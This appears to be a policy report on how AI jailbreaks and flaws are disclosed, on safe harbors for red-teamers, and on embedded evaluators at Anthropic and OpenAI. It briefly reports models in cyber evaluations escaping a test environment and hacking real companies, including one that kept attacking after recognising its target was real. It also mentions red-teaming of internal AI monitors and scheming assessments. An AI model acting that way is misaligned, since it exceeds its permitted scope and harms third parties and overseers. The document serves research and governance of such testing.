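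Their evidence comes partly from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues, so it shows how the fear of a ban affects research but not how common bans are. Some people wait until someone else has tested a company's tolerance, then copy what that person did. Others study milder problems than they otherwise would, or share their findings only with close contacts. Researchers also had a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI made it easier to get into the company's access programs.

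The legal risk is harder to judge. The main American computer-crime law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, forbids accessing a computer without authorization. In 2021 the Supreme Court interpreted the law narrowly, so breaking a website's terms is probably not a crime in itself, but it is still unclear how the law applies to jailbreaks. The Justice Department told federal prosecutors in 2022 not to charge good-faith security research. Its definition covers testing for "a security flaw or vulnerability", which may not include a chatbot explaining nerve agents. The policy also does not stop a company from suing.

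Copyright law adds another uncertainty. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. The US Copyright Office considers exemptions every three years, and a limited one already exists for security research. In 2024 the Office declined to recommend a new exemption for research on generative AI. It thought the obstacles researchers described came mostly from companies' control of their own platforms, which an exemption would not change. The deadline for petitions in the next round was 24 August 2026. Even if researchers win an exemption in that round, companies could still close the researchers' accounts.

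### Finding somewhere to send the report

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, examined 264 companies drawn from lists of AI products by the market research firm Gartner. They looked for each company's disclosure policy on bug bounty platforms, through search engines and on the company's own website, and found policies for 168. The other 96 companies (36%) had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities.

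Only 48 companies (18%) explicitly mentioned AI risks. Model providers did better than the rest. About half mentioned AI, and only 8% had no channel, compared with 68% of companies that sell data science and machine-learning platforms.

A company whose policy mentions AI may still refuse reports of jailbreaks. Policies accepted reports of jailbreaks only 27% of the time, compared with 71% for prompt injection and 90% for model extraction, in which an attacker copies a model by querying it. These figures must describe only the policies that take a position on each problem, because 27% of all 264 companies would be 71 companies, but only 48 mention AI. Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with a public database of AI incidents. Most of the incidents involved harmful content, while the vendors concentrated on technical vulnerabilities.

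The survey gives a small software company the same weight as Google, and a policy does not show how a company treats the reports it receives. A researcher with a dangerous jailbreak mostly needs to know what the largest developers accept. In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a concrete way to report one. For chemical and biological jailbreaks, researchers had to get into one of the two companies' bounties and sign its non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic also has an open program for cyber jailbreaks, which would not cover this researcher's chemical weapons jailbreak. It pays nothing, but lets researchers warn other companies and publish once they have agreed on the timing.

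Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programs. Google relies instead on feedback tools inside its products, because it thinks that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these tools, the "thumbs-down" button gave no acknowledgement, and the form for legal complaints warned that Google might take no action. Neither had a place to describe how a jailbreak worked. Google's reason is also unconvincing, because the longer a problem takes to fix, the earlier a company should want to hear about it.

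SpaceXAI directs reports about its models to an email address. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. This is one of the most serious failures a chatbot can have, but the only response was automatic. This single case does not prove that the company ignores all such reports.

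Companies may also have a legal reason to stay silent. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a written record of a model's risks could help someone suing the developer for negligence. It is unclear whether this has influenced how any company handles jailbreak reports. If it has, adding another inbox for reports will not help much unless someone outside the company also has a dated copy of the report.

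### Legal and technical safe harbors

Longpre and colleagues (2024) want developers to offer a safe harbor in two parts, a legal promise not to sue and a technical promise not to suspend accounts. Researchers need both, because someone who has lost their account gains little from a promise not to sue.

The technical promise is harder to keep, because a company's safeguards have to react before anyone knows why a user is asking for dangerous information. When OpenAI applied its normal enforcement to its own red-teamers, it banned them all, as the system should have. Longpre and colleagues suggest that companies could let trusted universities or nonprofits decide who gets a protected account. Alternatively, companies could keep their usual bans but give suspended researchers an explanation and a proper appeal. A researcher without an institution might have to rely on the appeal.

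Abusers who pretend to be researchers are not a serious problem for the legal promise. The company or a court can check afterwards whether the person reported the flaw and followed the rules, and the promise would not protect someone who sold the jailbreak.

Abuse is a more serious problem with protected accounts, because an abuser could already have what they wanted by the time anyone checks. A ban exemption is useful to an attacker even if all the other safeguards stay on. AISI's automated attack, for example, needed accounts that OpenAI and Anthropic would not ban, as well as hundreds of thousands of requests. A company could reduce the risk by limiting how many flagged requests a protected account may make and reviewing the account's records. An appeal after a ban is less useful to an abuser because the account stays closed during the appeal, but the closure also interrupts honest research.

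Many companies have adopted some form of legal safe harbor. Piao and colleagues found one in 67% of the disclosure policies that mentioned AI, compared with 18% of the others. However, Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that these promises may not cover jailbreaks if the company's program excludes them. A researcher could therefore be protected while looking for a way to steal a company's customer data, but not while testing whether its chatbot will help with a chemical weapon.

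### What a flaw report contains

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper, recommends that AI developers and testers adopt three practices from software security. Testers would submit standard flaw reports, developers would run disclosure programs that can coordinate on flaws affecting many systems, and developers would protect testers with safe harbors. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) adds that a report about a model's answers should include statistics on how often bad answers appear. A screenshot can show that a jailbreak worked once, but the developer also needs to know whether it works half the time or once in 200 attempts.

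The UK's National Cyber Security Centre and AISI set out principles for disclosure programs in September 2025. They wanted developers to define the scope clearly, complete their own reviews before inviting outsiders, and make reports easy to track and reproduce. They warned that a disclosure program alone does not make a system secure and that sorting through the reports takes work.

Several people behind the 2025 proposals then built a reporting tool. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) first compared 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts, including staff of the large developers. The systems' forms had 7 to 53 fields. Developers said that to fix a flaw they need to know the model, its version, how the person accessed it and where they were, but most forms asked only for the model's name. Only CERT/CC and Google asked whether the flaw was already public, although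 the people who receive reports consider this essential for deciding which reports to handle first.

FLARE-AI, released on 1 July 2026, is a free web form that anyone can use to report a flaw in any general-purpose AI system. It starts with three yes-or-no questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the answer to the last is yes, the form refers the person to the proper authorities instead of accepting the report, because possessing or submitting the evidence may be illegal. Other reports have up to 30 fields, six of which are required.

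Longpre and colleagues (2026) intend incident databases to receive only public information, while developers receive the full technical details. For the chemical weapons jailbreak, a sensible division might look like this:

| Field | What the researcher might enter | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
| System | Model, version, and whether the researcher used the website or the API | Anyone |
| Date and type of flaw | Found on 3 November; universal jailbreak | Anyone |
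| Possible harm | Detailed help with chemical weapons | Anyone |
| Frequency | Worked on 34 of 40 test questions | Anyone |
| Disclosure plan | Will publish a summary in 60 days | Anyone |
| Other systems affected | Also works on three other companies' models | Those companies and a coordinator at first, and the public after repairs |
| Description | The general class of attack | The same |
| Session identifiers | Codes that let the developer find the conversations in its records | Only the developer whose model produced them |
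| Steps to reproduce | Working prompts | Affected developers, and a coordinator if it needs to check the flaw |
| Evidence | The model's harmful answers, redacted where possible | The developer and, if necessary, a government specialist |

The public fields would let governments and customers count serious jailbreaks and compare how quickly companies fix them, without giving attackers a method. Publishing even this much would help attackers somewhat, because they would learn that a weakness exists and which model to try.

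The description in a flaw report needs the most care because people write it in their own words and can easily reveal too much. Longpre and colleagues include a sample report on an attack that extracted part of a commercial model. Its description names the product features the attack exploited, so a database that published the description would reveal the main idea even if it left out the steps to reproduce the attack. That attack was already public, but a report on a new jailbreak would need two descriptions, one for developers and one for everyone else.

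Session identifiers could reduce the amount of dangerous material in circulation, because the researcher may not need to send the prompts if the developer can find the conversation in its own records. This only works for the company whose model the researcher tested. The other three companies would still need either the prompts or a session on their own systems.

### Routing a report to everyone affected

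A researcher whose jailbreak works on several companies' models currently has to report it to each company separately. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that filling in the forms for a dozen organizations could take a day or more. Their reporting tool, FLARE-AI, suggests recipients based on the systems and type of flaw in the report, and the researcher chooses which ones receive it. The researcher can also download the report and send it themselves.

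One possible recipient is CERT/CC. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* describes what happens next. The report enters VINCE, CERT/CC's system for software flaws. Specialists review it and, if they think it warrants action, contact the affected developers and the companies that build products on their models. CERT/CC can also give the flaw a standard identification number and publish a note about it, so people know that several companies are dealing with the same problem.

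Reporting a flaw through CERT/CC would help an independent researcher because CERT/CC has contacts that an individual lacks, and a company would find it harder to claim that it never received the report. But CERT/CC cannot make a company fix a jailbreak, and its experts would have to judge answers about chemistry or biology, which are far from their usual work.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a coordinator to do more. Their proposed clearinghouse would grade every jailbreak by the same standard, notify all affected developers and relevant governments at once, and set an embargo. Afterwards it would help the researcher publish, pay a bounty funded by the developers, and release figures on how long each company took to fix its models. They see FLARE-AI as an early step towards such a clearinghouse.

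FLARE-AI was still a demonstration when it launched. It delivered reports only to the few organizations that had agreed to receive them. For the rest, it produced a list of recipients and a file to download. Longpre and colleagues had not yet measured whether it increased reporting or led to faster repairs. The large developers had advised on the design, but this did not commit them to act on the reports. Companies can also share jailbreaks with one another under an agreement arranged by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish how much its members use the agreement.

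An easy form could also attract many poor reports. Security researchers who advised on FLARE-AI warned that people might submit many near-copies of the same jailbreak with slightly different prompts, and suggested software that groups reports by meaning. Automatic routing could make the problem worse, and a coordinator that screens reports would save developers a great deal of work. If people submit 1,000 reports a month, only 50 are useful, and each takes 20 minutes to check, five developers who each receive every report would together spend about 1,670 hours a month checking them. If a coordinator checks all of the reports first and forwards only the useful ones to the five developers, the total is about 420 hours, including the coordinator's time.

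However, a coordinator that receives everyone's jailbreaks would also hold a collection of working attacks that criminals and spies would want to steal. FLARE-AI reduces this risk by not storing reports centrally, but copies still exist wherever it sends them. Longpre and colleagues describe delivery through a mix of automated connections and official email addresses, and email is a poor choice for sending working chemical weapons prompts to a dozen organizations. A coordinator could first circulate only the fields that are safe to share and ask which companies are affected, then arrange for those companies to get the prompts directly from the researcher. It could also delete its own copy once the companies had checked their repairs. Verifying reports would take longer, but the delay is probably worth it for the most dangerous jailbreaks.

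### Transluce's deadlines and categories

Until a coordinator sets common rules, testers have to write their own. Transluce wrote its disclosure policy partly to meet a requirement of AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluators. The policy treats security vulnerabilities differently from behavioral flaws.

For Transluce to count a flaw as a security vulnerability, the flaw must be reproducible, clearly defined and widely agreed to be undesirable. Malicious people must be able to use it to cause harm in the near term, and a specific, feasible fix must exist. The category covers ordinary software flaws and a small minority of safeguard weaknesses, such as universal jailbreaks and those that help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Transluce generally tells the developer about a vulnerability first, then the public no more than 60 days later. It may wait longer if both sides agree and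 the developer is making a real effort to fix the problem.

Transluce decides case by case whether to warn the developer before publishing behavioral flaws, such as flattery, manipulation and harmful responses to people with mental health problems. Keeping these flaws secret often protects nobody. If a chatbot encourages delusions, for example, publishing the flaw lets users protect themselves by choosing another product and gives criminals little to exploit.

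Transluce allows itself several exceptions. It may withhold details that would do more harm than good, hold back some test prompts to check a fix, and remove personal information. It may also disclose less if it has signed an agreement that limits disclosure. It may skip advance notice to a developer that has no reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbor, or that has retaliated against researchers.

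Suppose Transluce finds a universal jailbreak that works on models from four companies. Its policy allows it to tell all four, but does not require this or set a common date. If it told the first company on 1 March and the others on 31 March, and published 60 days after the first notice, the others would have half as long to make repairs. Notifying all four on the same day and agreeing on one publication date would be better. Otherwise, the first company to finish might announce its repair and describe the attack while the other three were still exposed.

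Under the exception for uncooperative developers, Transluce could choose not to warn one of the four in advance if it has no safe harbor, and that company's engineers would learn of the jailbreak at the same time as attackers. The prospect of losing advance warning might persuade companies to adopt safe harbors, but it would put users at risk who had no say in the decision. For a jailbreak this dangerous, Transluce should probably warn the company anyway, which its policy permits.

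The 60-day limit works worst for an open-weight model that thousands of people have already downloaded. The developer can release a better version but cannot change the old copies, so they remain exposed however long the wait is. Transluce's definition of a security vulnerability also fits this case awkwardly. The jailbreak is universal, which suggests a vulnerability, but the definition requires a feasible fix, and there may not be one. Transluce could treat the jailbreak as a behavioral flaw or use its exception for dangerous information, which mentions open-weight models.

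The exception seems the better choice. Transluce could say that the model has a universal jailbreak and keep the prompts secret indefinitely. It could also privately warn companies that host the model, since they can put classifiers around their own copies. Attackers can already strip the safeguards from many open-weight models by fine-tuning them, so publishing the prompts might not make that one model much more dangerous. But the same prompts might work on closed models, whose developers could still fix the problem. Transluce would need to check whether they do before publishing anything.

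### One fault and four announcements

In the summer of 2026, several companies learned of a shared problem with no one to coordinate them. Irregular, a security firm that tests models' hacking abilities for AI developers, had accidentally left a test environment connected to the internet. The models were supposed to attack fictional companies in a closed simulation, but some broke into real ones. Because this was a fault in a tester's equipment rather than a jailbreak, and Irregular already worked with the developers, the case should have been easier to coordinate than a report from a stranger.

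Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began checking its records after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a different test and broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs, found three incidents and told Irregular. Two days later, Irregular notified OpenAI of an incident involving its models and mentioned related ones at other companies, according to OpenAI (2026). Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, quotes Irregular as saying it had notified all "relevant labs" in late July.

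| Company | How it learned of the problem | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Found it on 24 July and told Irregular on 27 July | 30 July |
| OpenAI | Irregular told it on 29 July | 4 August |
| Meta | Irregular told it in late July | First week of August |
| Google | Irregular told it in late July | 18 September |

Google confirmed its three incidents only after *The Wall Street Journal* had reported them or was preparing to. The published accounts credit the newspaper with the story. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google had not thought the incidents required public disclosure. According to TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026), Google said the break-ins did no damage and the affected organizations had been told.

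Google's confirmation came about 51 days after Irregular notified OpenAI, so it would have met a 60-day limit. But Irregular said in September that it had resolved all known issues weeks earlier, so by then no repairs still depended on secrecy.

The separate announcements also made the problem harder to understand. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, points out that four companies losing control of their models suggests a problem with what AI can do, whereas one badly configured test environment is a problem with managing a supplier. The distinction is fair, but the models' behavior also mattered, since one Anthropic model recognized that its target was real and kept attacking.

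Irregular could have disclosed the extent of the problem earlier. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reported on 7 August that the firm had described the three incidents then known as the same problem, but would not say whether it had affected other clients. Irregular may have owed those clients confidentiality, and its investigation was still under way. Google was already one of the affected companies, but the public did not find out for another six weeks.

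A coordinator such as CERT/CC could have asked Irregular for a private list of affected clients, set one disclosure date, and published a single notice explaining the cause. The notice would not have needed to name the hacked organizations or describe how the models got in. Google might still have refused to take part, but the coordinator could have said that another developer was affected without naming it. Other testing firms could have used the notice to check their environments for the same mistake. Instead, they had to infer the cause from the companies' separate posts while Irregular worked on a white paper about running such tests safely.

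## Evaluators embedded at Anthropic and OpenAI

Confidentiality also limits red-teamers who work inside a company, since they usually have to promise to keep its secrets before seeing them. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed terms with outside evaluators that settle some confidentiality questions in advance, including what a company may remove from a report before publication.

Besides red-teaming, these embedded evaluators read internal documents, interview employees and judge whether the company has described its risks correctly.

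### The two sets of terms

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The following month, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable AI models, had started work. Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive, so it lets evaluators see the material and publish their conclusions. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consultancy Accenture also evaluate Anthropic, but with less access and more limited rights to publish.

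The six members of the METR team have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, according to the terms that Syzov (2026) quotes on the Ukrainian site InternetUA. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the team as they would with colleagues.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) followed in mid-November and named METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Apollo Research tests models for scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals their developers did not intend. Goodfire studies the internal workings of models.

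| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What they can see | Internal tools and information, roughly as Anthropic's own risk teams do | Whatever their agreed scope requires |
| What they assess | Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices | A scope that OpenAI agrees with each assessor |
| What the company may remove | Narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Confidential information |
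| Control over publication | Anthropic has no veto | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can ask for a delay |

Anthropic's redaction terms look better for the public, because it is easier to hold a company to a fixed list than to a general category of confidential information. METR may publicly object to a redaction it thinks is unjustified, provided it does not reveal what Anthropic removed. Such an objection could embarrass Anthropic, but Anthropic still decides what readers see.

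Delaying publication is reasonable when an evaluator has found a flaw that attackers could still use, and Transluce's policy allows for this. A delay is harder to justify when the evaluator has found that a company misjudged a risk, because publishing that finding wouldn't help attackers.

OpenAI's approach lets specialists concentrate on what they know. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists a July assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception, scheming and sabotage, which compared the model with versions saved before its release. Apollo has also called for outside assessments of training runs. An embedded evaluator could follow a run as it happens, instead of seeing only the finished model shortly before release. Goodfire's speciality requires reading a model's activations, so its work could become an early test of white-box access to a closed model.

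The disadvantage is that a serious problem may lie outside all four agreed scopes. A specialist in deception, for example, might have had no reason to look for the configuration errors that AISI found at OpenAI in 2025. OpenAI has described its outside testing as open-ended, with teams applying their own methods, but each team assesses a particular capability. METR's broader remit at Anthropic reduces this risk, though six people cannot examine everything.

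### Testing the terms against AEF-1

The AI Evaluator Forum is an association of organisations that test AI systems. Its AEF-1 standard sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in outside evaluations. Evaluators adopt the standard themselves, which gives them a common reason to refuse poor terms. If enough of them follow it, a developer will find it harder to switch to a less demanding evaluator.

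The AEF-1 standard calls for evaluators to obtain enough access and resources for their work. SecureBio, which helped write the standard, says it meets this condition by testing pre-release models that are as close as possible to the version customers will use, including the tools and reasoning settings. AISI saw why this condition matters when OpenAI gave it a wrongly configured version of GPT-5.5.

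METR's access at Anthropic goes well beyond this kind of pre-release test, although Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models. At OpenAI, whether an assessor has enough access depends on the scope of the assessment. An assessor might have enough to judge whether a model schemes but far too little to judge whether the company would notice.

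Independence is harder to assess. Anthropic says its evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment for its first large assessment with employee-like access. METR did accept free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data. It can afford to work unpaid because it raises money elsewhere. METR's *Updates* reports commitments of about $71 million in six months.

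Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time, and the two organisations are socially too close. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably force METR to withdraw from the work if they applied to it.

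Gyges wrote this a month before Anthropic announced the terms, but the point about revocable access still applies. Anthropic compared METR's team to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but a bank cannot remove its examiners. Anthropic chose its evaluators, and no law requires it to keep them. The criticism about closeness is also fair, though METR has since publicly disagreed with Anthropic on an important point.

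Philanthropy can support a few nonprofits but may not sustain a whole industry of evaluators. Tech Policy Press published a proposal for the leading companies to pay into a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum would start. This would make evaluators less dependent on any one company, but if the companies controlled the fund, evaluators would still depend on them as a group. Brundage and colleagues, who include staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, also want evaluators to disclose all financial relationships and to wait before moving between auditing and industry.

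Both arrangements do worst on transparency. Anthropic and OpenAI allow evaluators to publish, and SecureBio already publishes some of its reports separately from the developer's, but a published report can still lack the evidence readers need to check it.

### What METR has published

METR's most conventional red-teaming targeted the systems that companies use to monitor their internal AI agents for misbehaviour. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems and had found several new vulnerabilities. On 22 October, it reported a similar three-week test at OpenAI, in which one person from METR and another from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, also found new vulnerabilities.

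Customers cannot send requests to these internal monitors, so even a skilled subscriber could not have done this work. The government collaborations of 2025 left open how much red-teamers need inside access, but testing a company's internal defences clearly requires it.

The larger assessment was a study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, not red-teaming. METR staff equivalent to two and a half full-time employees worked on it between 12 August and 29 October, or about half a year of work for one person. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed benchmark results, computing power, staff numbers and internal use of AI.

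METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times.

The estimate rests mainly on Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. On this index, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but called this judgement substantially uncertain.

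On the same day, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. This is the best evidence so far that an embedded evaluator will contradict its host. METR had also seen a private version of the report and a great deal of other data, and an outsider with only the public version would have had little basis for the same finding.

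### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic's October announcement limits redactions to narrow categories. METR's November report describes a broader power to redact "any non-public information". METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The work began two months before the announcement, so it may have started under different terms. The narrow categories may also cover a lot of information when the subject is how a company builds its models.

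METR could still tell readers that Anthropic had used its redaction rights and whether important findings depended on the redacted material. It also included a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted hidden.

The same kind of review had caused much less trouble in the spring. METR (2026) examined five redactions in Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and concluded that disclosing any of them would have done Anthropic some harm without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk. METR objected mainly to how Anthropic had labeled the redactions. For instance, one passage marked as intellectual property was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property.

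The difference between March and November comes partly from the subject, since few things are more valuable to a competitor than knowing how a rival speeds up its research. It also comes from the evaluator's access. When a subscriber finds a jailbreak, the company needs to worry only about the attack details, because the subscriber knows nothing about its computing budget. An evaluator who has seen budgets, staffing data and results for unreleased models could do harm with any of them, so the company wants more control over what the evaluator publishes.

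Companies also have to consider that someone may steal their secrets from an evaluator. In 2026, attackers stole a key that METR used to access public AI models, and later systematically probed METR's publicly accessible infrastructure. METR believes they did not access any sensitive information.

Anthropic said its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Keeping research methods secret mainly protects a company from its competitors, unlike withholding a working jailbreak, which protects the public from attackers. Anthropic can argue, perhaps rightly, that faster competitors would also make AI development more dangerous, but a company would want to keep these secrets even if they had no bearing on safety.

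In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) objects to relying on private judgement in this field. Cotra values outside evaluators but thinks it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing", because companies seldom make standard claims about risk that anyone could cleanly check. The science of whether people might lose control of AI is too young to have settled methods, whereas financial auditors can ask the public to trust their conclusions because other accountants would apply the same rules to the same accounts.

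METR's report supports this objection, stating that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very uncertain about it. Readers who cannot see the evidence cannot choose between an acceleration of 1.1 and one of 2.9, so they must trust METR's judgement where another expert would be most likely to disagree. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports a related remark by Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, that repeatable tests matter as well as access.

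The objection is weaker for ordinary red-teaming than for an analysis of Anthropic's internal staffing data, which nobody outside the company can repeat. If an evaluator reports that a classifier stopped 60 of 100 attacks, another team can run its own attacks on it and compare the results, even if the first team keeps its prompts secret.

Several measures could reduce what the public loses when reports are redacted. Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a redacted report while giving the full version to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. A second evaluator could read the same evidence and say whether it reached the same conclusion, which would expose the company's secrets to only a few more people. Redactions could also expire, because the industry moves so fast that information about computing budgets and research methods loses much of its commercial value within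 a year or two. Publishing it late would still let others check whether METR had judged well.

Companies had even more control over what was published earlier in the year. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and other private information. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then approved which non-public facts it could use in the public report. Letting a company redact only fixed categories of information is better than this approval process, provided the company keeps to those categories.

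### The dismissals at OpenAI

Embedded evaluators learn much of what they know from employees, who risk their jobs if they say too much. On 8 October 2026, safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni published a letter about their dismissals from OpenAI the week before.

According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), Korbak was told that the firing was because of how the researcher had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate how its agents came to break into Hugging Face. Korbak said that "talking to METR" was part of the job and that OpenAI gave no further details. METR had published its findings on the incident in late August.

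Balesni had worked with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. According to the letter, Balesni took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. The researchers feared that OpenAI's internal and external statements about the dismissals would discourage others from disagreeing openly about safety. They also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company.

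OpenAI replied the next day that "a thorough investigation found" the researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It denied that the dismissals were about safety or speaking out, and said it could not do its work without a high degree of trust. It did not say what information the researchers had shared, or with whom.

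The two accounts are partly compatible. An employee whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still tell the evaluator something that company rules forbid. A company can also enforce a real rule more strictly against people whose disclosures embarrass it. Outsiders cannot tell which happened without knowing what the researchers shared and what their managers had allowed, and OpenAI has reasons to keep both private.

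The dispute did not end METR's work with OpenAI. METR published its test of the company's monitors two weeks after the letter, and OpenAI included METR among its embedded assessors in November. The effect on employees is harder to see. If they become more cautious, an evaluator may keep the same formal access but hear less from them, without knowing what it has missed.

A written safe harbor rule could reduce this problem. It would list the subjects employees may discuss with an evaluator, name who decides in doubtful cases, and commit the company not to punish anyone who follows it in good faith. Anthropic's encouragement to treat METR's staff like colleagues helps, but a list of permitted subjects would protect employees better. California's AI safety law protects employees who report serious risks to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people within the company,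 but it does not cover reports to a private evaluator such as METR.

### What the law requires

A right to inspect lets a particular person or body see evidence that a developer holds, while a duty to publish gives everyone access, but possibly only to what the developer chose to write. Existing laws seldom provide both for the same material.

The European Union has the strongest right to inspect. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models under the AI Act, either when a company's documents are not enough to judge compliance or to investigate a Europe-wide risk. It may appoint independent experts and demand access to a model through an API or to its source code. The Next Web (2026) reported that the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is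 higher.

The Commission must protect trade secrets it learns this way. An inspection could therefore lead to a fine or a repair without the public seeing the evidence, much as METR's report gave conclusions without most of the best evidence for them. Unlike METR, however, the Commission cannot lose its access because a developer dislikes the findings.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models covers private evaluators. Companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. They must have qualified outside evaluators test their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched early and found nobody suitable. The second exception could matter a great deal while there are few evaluators and no agreement on who is qualified. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) shows that its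 AI Office was still asking experts in June what qualifications and independence to require.

The code also protects evaluators who study a model after its release. A signatory may not retaliate against them for publishing their findings if they test in good faith and follow the signatory's disclosure policy. That policy can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days, which is a firmer limit than an open-ended power to request delays. These protections come closer to a right to publish than anything in the American state laws.

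Illinois will be the first American state to require outside scrutiny of frontier AI developers. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) reports that large developers will need an independent audit every year from 2028. The value of the audits will depend on how much the auditors can see and who may read the results. Brundage and colleagues recommend a body that would supervise the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation, as happens in American financial auditing.

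California's law, in force since January 2026, mostly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework, report serious incidents, and say how far they use outside evaluators. They may redact published documents to protect trade secrets or public safety, but must explain the redactions as far as they can and keep the full version for five years. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires published frameworks and incident reports. Neither law requires developers to have outsiders test their models.

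None of these laws requires Anthropic to give METR's full report to a legislature that asks for it. On 27 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, asked for an unredacted copy. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December because the redacted material was commercially sensitive and could help other developers advance faster. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

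Byrne (2026) replied the same day, saying that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety. Byrne accepted that there was a case for withholding the material from the public, but asked for a confidential copy and gave the company until 11 December to reply. Anthropic's stated reason is a good argument against publication but a much weaker one against this request, because a committee that kept the report confidential would not accelerate anyone.
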